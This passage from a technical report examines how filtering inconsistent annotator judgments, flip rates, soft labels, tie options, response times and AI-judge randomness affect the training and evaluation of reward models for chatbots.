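More surprisingly, the ordinary reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained didn't tend to give contested pairs smaller margins than agreed ones, as a model that reflected close calls would. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair, was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Training on every label didn't help, and two much larger public reward models did no better.

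Keeping inconsistent judgments is not enough to make a reward model give similar scores to responses that people find nearly equal. The model learns from many pairs at once, so if longer responses usually win, it may score the longer response clearly higher even when people are evenly split. According to the information argument, labels on close pairs can improve estimates of what people value, but they don't help if the model can't represent what makes those pairs close.

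The researchers had more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. It raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy. It needs several people's labels on each pair, including conflicting ones, so a company that had already filtered out disagreement couldn't use it. The result also doesn't show how a reward model treats pairs on which each person wavers.

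### Filters also change the mix of topics

If annotators flip more on requests for advice than on math problems, a consistency filter will leave less advice in a dataset. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with a different kind of filter in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They compared the labels in five public datasets with a reward model's scores, and in four of the datasets the two agreed on only 70% to 80% of pairs. They then built a new dataset from pairs with well-written prompts, labels that matched the reward model's scores, and high-scoring preferred responses.

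The filtered dataset was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, and a Llama model trained on it with DPO did slightly better on average, at 54.2 against 54.0. But the model became worse at following precise instructions, writing code and solving the harder of two sets of math problems. Requests for information had fallen from 48.6% of the data to 28.5%, and reasoning tasks from 19.0% to 5.8%. (The exact shares are doubtful, since the paper also puts TuluDPO's share of information requests at 38%.)

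Djuhera and colleagues restored about 20,000 pairs, mostly math and code, plus some information and reasoning tasks with slightly worse prompts. The average score rose to 56.0, and the three weak areas recovered to above their original levels. The filter had removed pairs that the model needed, even though its test seemed sensible. A company that drops pairs with inconsistent judgments could check for the same problem by comparing the share of pairs kept in each topic, and sample more heavily from the topics that lose the most.

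### Tests built from clear pairs

A consistency filter might make a reward model exaggerate the margins between the scores it gives to responses, and most tests of reward models can't detect this. A typical test counts how often the reward model scores the better response higher. Doubling every margin leaves this count unchanged, so the exaggeration doesn't show up until the company trains a chatbot against the scores.

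The choice of test pairs can hide other losses. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and other test designers prefer clear pairs because each test pair needs a correct answer. Suppose a reward model trained on filtered data is right on 95% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones, while a model trained on all the data is right on 93% and 62%. On an even mixture, the second model is more accurate, at 77.5% to the first model's 75%. On a test that contains only clear pairs, the first model scores two points higher, and the company will conclude that filtering helped.

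Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge declared a winner on 74% of contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as on agreed ones. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge usually favored complying. A chatbot that follows a different but reasonable policy will lose points in such a test, so the researchers recommend evaluating general ability only on prompts where people agree. This is sensible for comparing chatbots, but a test without contested pairs can't be used to decide whether to filter them out of the training data.

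The DPO experiments are also hard to interpret because they relied on AI judges. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and related models judged the chatbots trained on them. A filter that keeps the pairs whose labels another AI model can most easily predict may raise a chatbot's scores from AI judges without making it more useful to people.

RewardBench 2, a newer test, covers part of the gap with a category called Ties, which checks whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally correct answers and lower scores to wrong ones. The 8-billion-parameter model from Liu, Zeng and colleagues scored higher overall than all twelve models listed beside it from other teams or earlier work, but nine of the twelve scored higher on Ties. Filtering may not be the cause, since the same group's earlier reward model of the same size scored lower on Ties, at 74.1 against 81.2. Still, the result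 shows that a reward model can have the highest average score without being especially good at recognizing when answers are equally good.

A company could detect the doubling only by comparing the reward model's probabilities with people's choices on unfiltered pairs. If annotators choose A 60% of the time and the reward model gives A a probability of 69%, the model ranks the pair correctly, but its margin is twice what it should be.

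## Whether flip rates can measure strength of preference

If people flip more often on closer pairs, a company could use the flips to estimate how close each pair is. A single choice shows which response an annotator prefers, but not how strongly. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* why strength of preference is useful. If an annotator strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, she should prefer B to C, even though she never compared them. Strength also matters when a choice carries risk, because a slight preference for a good outcome over a mediocre one may not justify a small chance of disaster.

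### Converting flips into margins

An annotator who chooses her favored response with probability p flips with probability f = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(1 − 2f)) / 2

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of p equal the margin times the annotator's sensitivity. The table shows the result for three flip rates, each measured on 400 repeats.

| Flip rate | Probability of choosing the favored response | Log-odds | 95% range for the log-odds |
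|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 to 0.78 |
| 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.15 to 1.63 |
| 0.095 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.65 to 3.34 |

Even with 400 repeats, the company can't distinguish a faint preference from a tie. When the responses are exactly tied, the measured flip rate exceeds 0.5 by chance about half the time. The formula then has no solution, and the company can only record a margin of zero. A flip rate also doesn't show which response the annotator favors, so the company has to work that out from the choices.

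### Training on soft labels

A *soft label* records a probability of preference instead of a single winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it as an estimate of the true probability that one response beats the other, which a company can get by averaging repeated judgments. With q for the soft label and d for the reward model's margin between A and B, the penalty in training becomes

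penalty = −q·log σ(d) − (1 − q)·log σ(−d)

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives a loss of this form, with an extra scaling factor. When q = 1, it reduces to the ordinary penalty for a win by A, which keeps shrinking as the margin grows. When q = 0.6, the penalty is smallest at a margin of 0.41 and rises beyond it. Suppose the reward model's margin is 1.39, which gives A a probability of 0.8. A soft label of 0.6 would then push the margin down as strongly as an ordinary label for A would push it up.

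If ten people judge a pair and six choose A, training on their ten individual labels has the same total effect as training on ten soft labels of 0.6. A company that already trains on every judgment therefore gains nothing by averaging them. Flip rates could help only by adding information from elsewhere, such as repeats of similar pairs.

But that information is easy to misuse. Suppose a company has one judgment per pair, and repeats of similar pairs suggest that annotators choose their favored response 80% of the time. If the company records each choice as 0.8 instead of 1, it counts the same randomness twice. One choice in five already goes to the less favored response, so the favored response gets a label of 0.8 on four pairs out of five and 0.2 on the fifth. The average is 0.68, so the reward model learns a margin of 0.75 instead of 1.39. A consistency filter would instead have doubled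 the margin.

A safer use of flip rates is to check the scale of an existing reward model. The company could collect pairs to which the model gives a margin of about 1.39 and have annotators judge each pair twice. If the annotators share the same preferences and the scale is right, they should flip on about 32% of the repeats. If they flip on 44%, the model's margins are about twice as large as they should be.

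### How many judgments it takes

To estimate p for a single pair to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, a company that counts how often A wins needs about 1.96²·p(1 − p)/0.1² judgments, or 92 when p is 0.6. If it instead shows the pair twice to each annotator and counts only the flips, it needs roughly 600 repeats, or 1,200 judgments, for the same accuracy. Counting flips makes sense mainly when the company combines different pairs, because "A" then has no common meaning.

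No company will collect 92 judgments of every pair, so companies have to combine repeats from similar pairs or from several people. Combining pairs can hide differences between them. If half of the pairs in a group are exact ties and annotators choose the better response 95% of the time on the other half, the group's flip rate is about 30%. That flip rate converts to log-odds of 1.50, which is far too high for the ties and only about half the true value for the other pairs.

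Flip rates also don't show whether annotators agree with one another. Suppose half of the annotators choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose B 80% of the time. The flip rate is 32%, which correctly indicates that each person has a fairly clear preference. But A wins only half of the judgments, so the soft label for the group should be 0.5. A reward model with one score per response can represent the even split or one side's preference, but not both. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a set of reward models, aiming to reproduce the split in people's choices.

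The converted number also depends on who judged the pairs, because it combines margin with sensitivity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind RLHF, notes that annotators may differ in expertise, attention and consistency. If the same annotators judge every group of pairs with the same care, the company can still learn that one group has twice the margin of another. To compare groups judged by different people, it needs one of the models that estimate sensitivity.

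### Memory and practice

The conversion assumes that each judgment is independent of earlier ones, but annotators remember some of their earlier answers. If they copy their first answer on 40% of repeats, an exact tie will have a flip rate of 30% instead of 50%, and the formula will give it log-odds of 1.49 instead of 0. It will give a pair with true log-odds of 2.94 an estimate of 3.50. Memory therefore distorts the estimates most for the closest pairs, which are the ones the company most wants to identify.

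People also change how they choose as they gain experience. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, analyzed data from 155 people who chose between 47 pairs of lotteries four times each. In a second experiment, 28 people chose between 72 pairs 12 times each, spread over three days within a week. Across all comparisons between showings of the same pair, people made the same choice 80.7% of the time in the first experiment and 76.0% in the second. In both experiments, they became more consistent as they repeated the choices.

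The participants' choices increasingly fitted simple rules, such as avoiding the lottery with the worst possible outcome. They didn't get better at picking the lottery with the higher average payoff, and in the first experiment they picked it less often over time. An annotator might similarly start out weighing clarity against safety and end up just looking for numbered steps. Her flip rate would fall, and the company would conclude that her preferences had become stronger.

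The regression estimates from the first experiment imply that someone who flipped on 20% of choices between the first and second rounds would flip on about 16.5% between the third and fourth. The converted margin would rise from 2.06 to 2.31 in log-odds, a modest but noticeable increase, even though the lotteries were the same. Much of the increase in consistency came right after the earliest comparison, so a practice round might reduce the problem.

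Spicer and colleagues also found that people were less consistent when more rounds separated the two showings. So a company can't directly compare flip rates from repeats an hour apart with those from repeats a week apart. But it can shuffle the pairs, because showing the lotteries in the same order each time made no difference to consistency.

### Asking how much better

A company could avoid repeating comparisons by asking annotators whether the winner is slightly or much better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 73.9% of their "much better" judgments and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, which weakly suggests that these labels reflect strength of preference.

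One way to use such ratings is to subtract an offset m from the winner's margin, so that the penalty becomes −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), with a larger m for "much better". This makes the reward model separate the two scores further when annotators state a stronger preference, but its margins no longer match the probabilities of people's choices. For example, if annotators choose A 80% of the time and say "much better" whichever response they pick, the reward model learns a margin of 2.15 with m = 1, compared with 1.39 without the offset.

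ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of the ratings. It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest within a group, such as one annotator's judgments. It then trains the reward model to give stronger comparisons larger score differences, while still scoring each winner above its loser. An annotator who says "much better" too readily does little harm, because the method compares her ratings only with one another. If a group contains just one comparison, the method is the same as ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

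They tested it on MultiPref, where annotators had marked each preference as clear or slight. Across 30 training runs per method, ranking comparisons by stated strength raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over ordinary training, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking them by agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair raised the score by 3.0 points. Ranking by agreement also matched the final score from ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

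Stated strength may have done poorly partly because it had only two levels, so the method couldn't rank two comparisons that both had the more common label. Kaufmann and colleagues also suspect that people's reports of preference strength are noisy. Part of any improvement can come from the training method itself, since even random rankings beat the main version of ordinary training on held-out MultiPref pairs, though they didn't help on RewardBench 2.

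The larger gain came from agreement between annotators. ResponseRank could rank groups of comparisons by flip rate in the same way, but the experiments didn't include repeated judgments. Agreement depends on differences in taste as well as strength of preference, so when people with firm preferences disagree about a pair, the method will treat it as a weak preference.

### Letting annotators call a tie

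If the screen offers a tie option, an annotator who finds two responses equally good can report this in one judgment, whereas discovering it through forced choices would take many. The simplest way to train on ties is to give them a soft label of 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) does this for comparisons between two recordings of an AI agent's behavior, following a loss that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017.

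Dropping ties has a similar effect to dropping flips. Suppose 100 annotators judge a pair, and 60 choose A, 15 choose B and 25 call it a tie. If the company drops the ties, A wins 80% of the remaining votes, and the reward model learns a margin of 1.39. If it counts each tie as half a vote for each side, A's share is 72.5% and the margin is 0.97. The second margin is closer to what the annotators' choices would have produced without a tie option, provided those who called a tie would have split evenly. Kaufmann and colleagues dropped ties from their data but suggest that future versions could use them as a sign of a small difference.

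The 2024 loss treats "no preference" and "equal preference" identically, so it pushes the scores together both when an annotator has judged the options equal and when the annotator has no opinion. This is right only in the first case, which is another reason to offer a separate "can't judge" option.

People also differ in how readily they call a tie, so the share of ties, like the flip rate, depends on both the person and the margin.

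### Timing the choice

People tend to decide more slowly when two options are close. Psychologists explain this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold on one side. The narrower the margin between the options, the more slowly the balance tends to move toward a threshold, so the decision takes longer and is more likely to be wrong.

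Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of this model to train reward models. With d for the margin and a for the height of the threshold,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a·d))

average decision time = a(2p − 1)/d, or a² for an exact tie

The first line is the Bradley-Terry model again, with 2a in place of sensitivity. For a = 1, the table gives the average decision time as a share of the time for an exact tie.

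| Probability of choosing the favored response | Flip rate | Decision time relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Decision times are most useful for measuring strength of preference when annotators rarely flip. They almost never flip when p is 0.95 or 0.99, but they still decide noticeably faster at 0.99. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from learning a linear reward function from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes the error grow far more slowly.

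Decision times could also help separate margin from caution. Suppose one annotator has a high threshold (a = 2) and a narrow margin (d = 0.2), and another has a low threshold (a = 0.5) and a wide margin (d = 0.8). Both choose their favored response 69% of the time and flip on 43% of repeats, but the second decides 16 times as fast. The company can calculate a·d from each annotator's choices, and d/a by dividing 2p − 1 by the annotator's average time. Multiplying the two gives d², and its square root is the margin.

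Choices and response times can separate inattention from a near-tie only if inattentive annotators differ from attentive ones in how much evidence they require before choosing. If a distracted annotator takes in evidence more slowly, her choices and response times will look exactly like those of an attentive person with a weaker preference. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, slower participants made less stable choices. Requiring more evidence should have made their choices more stable, so differences in how much evidence participants required can't be the main explanation there.

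Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that researchers can't infer preferences from inconsistent choices alone without assuming something about the randomness behind them. Suppose an annotator favors the numbered steps for cleaning wine off a carpet on 60% of occasions, by a margin of 0.5, and the warning about bleach on the other 40%, by a margin of 3. She chooses the steps more often, but on average she values the response with the warning more, by 0.9. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices would rank the steps higher. Her response times could reveal the mistake, because she would choose the steps slowly and the warning quickly. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that when response times satisfy a simple condition, researchers can tell which option a person prefers, whatever the distribution of the randomness.

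A similar problem arises when different people have preferences of different strengths. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to recover a mixed group's average preference from choices and response times, without knowing who made which choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the ratio of choice to response time to adapt a reward model to new types of annotator, and proves that choices alone are not always enough to do this. Both papers rely on the drift-diffusion model.

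These results are mostly mathematical, and evidence from real annotators is much weaker. In their largest experiment, Sawarni and colleagues used real images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples, but simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model. Their method learned the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, as it should when the data follow the model exactly. Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times from MultiPref and found them useless as a measure of strength of preference. They suggest the times were too long because annotators also had to rate strength, choose categories and give reasons.

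Reading is probably an even bigger obstacle. Suppose an annotator takes a minute to read two responses and, when they are exactly tied, five seconds to decide between them. Under the model, she would decide only about 0.7 seconds faster when p is 0.8. Small differences in the length or difficulty of the text would hide that. A company could start timing after she finishes reading, but people often make up their minds as they read. Still, recording the times would cost almost nothing, and according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, the standard preference datasets for chatbots don't include them.

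### Flip rates of AI judges

Many companies use AI models to compare responses, and they can run a model on the same pair as often as they like. If each run starts without a record of the others, memory and practice don't affect the result. This makes it feasible to collect 92 judgments of one pair, though doing so for 10,000 pairs would still take 920,000 runs.

AI judges sometimes change their verdict when they judge the same case again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which the judge picks the better of two chatbots or calls a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. On average, then, two of its runs differed on somewhere between 26% and 39% of cases, although some of these changes were to or from a tie rather than full reversals.

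The flip rate of an AI judge depends on its settings as well as on the pair. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. If the judge answers with a single word, the model divides its log-odds by the temperature before the draw. Suppose a judge chooses A with probability 0.6 at a temperature of 1.

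| Temperature | Probability of choosing A | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Temperature therefore acts like the inverse of sensitivity. The judge's underlying preference is the same in every row, but someone who saw only the flip rates would conclude that it ranged from faint to absolute. For a one-word verdict, a company can correct for this by multiplying the log-odds by the temperature, or it can read the probabilities directly without repeating the question. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the verdict also depends on which reasoning it produces, and this correction no longer works.

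Turning off the randomness removes the flips without making the judge more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with the original article. The table shows the judges' accuracy against human labels, with consistent and inconsistent summaries weighted equally.

| Judge | Single run, average | No randomness | Majority of three runs |
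|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

They conclude that turning off the randomness reduces accuracy, but the drops are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The gains from a majority vote are clearer. Repeated runs therefore contain information that a single verdict doesn't, and a company could keep more of it than a majority vote does by using the share of verdicts as a soft label.

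But an AI judge's margin may not match a person's. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 short answers three times each on a 100-point scale. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine people, whose own scores correlated with one another at an average of 0.97. The models scored single responses rather than choosing between two, but the results show that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still match people's judgments poorly.

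Some researchers use an AI model's margin instead of its flip rate. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on human preferences, used it to label more pairs, and then trained a larger model on those labels. They weighted each pair by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the small model assigned to its preferred response. By the formula for flips, this weight equals √(1 − 2f), so a pair with a flip rate of 32% would get a weight of 0.6 and one with 48% would get 0.2. With human labels on only 30% of the pairs, this method did better than training on human labels for all the pairs.

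That result comes from single training runs, and a reward model, not people, scored the trained models. A low weight makes a close pair matter less, but the pair still pushes the preferred response's score upward, however large its lead over the other response already is. A soft label of 0.6 would instead push the lead back down once it passed 0.41.

A company would need repeated judgments from both AI judges and people to find out whether they are inconsistent on the same pairs. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, existing benchmarks contain no data on how often human judges agree with themselves.
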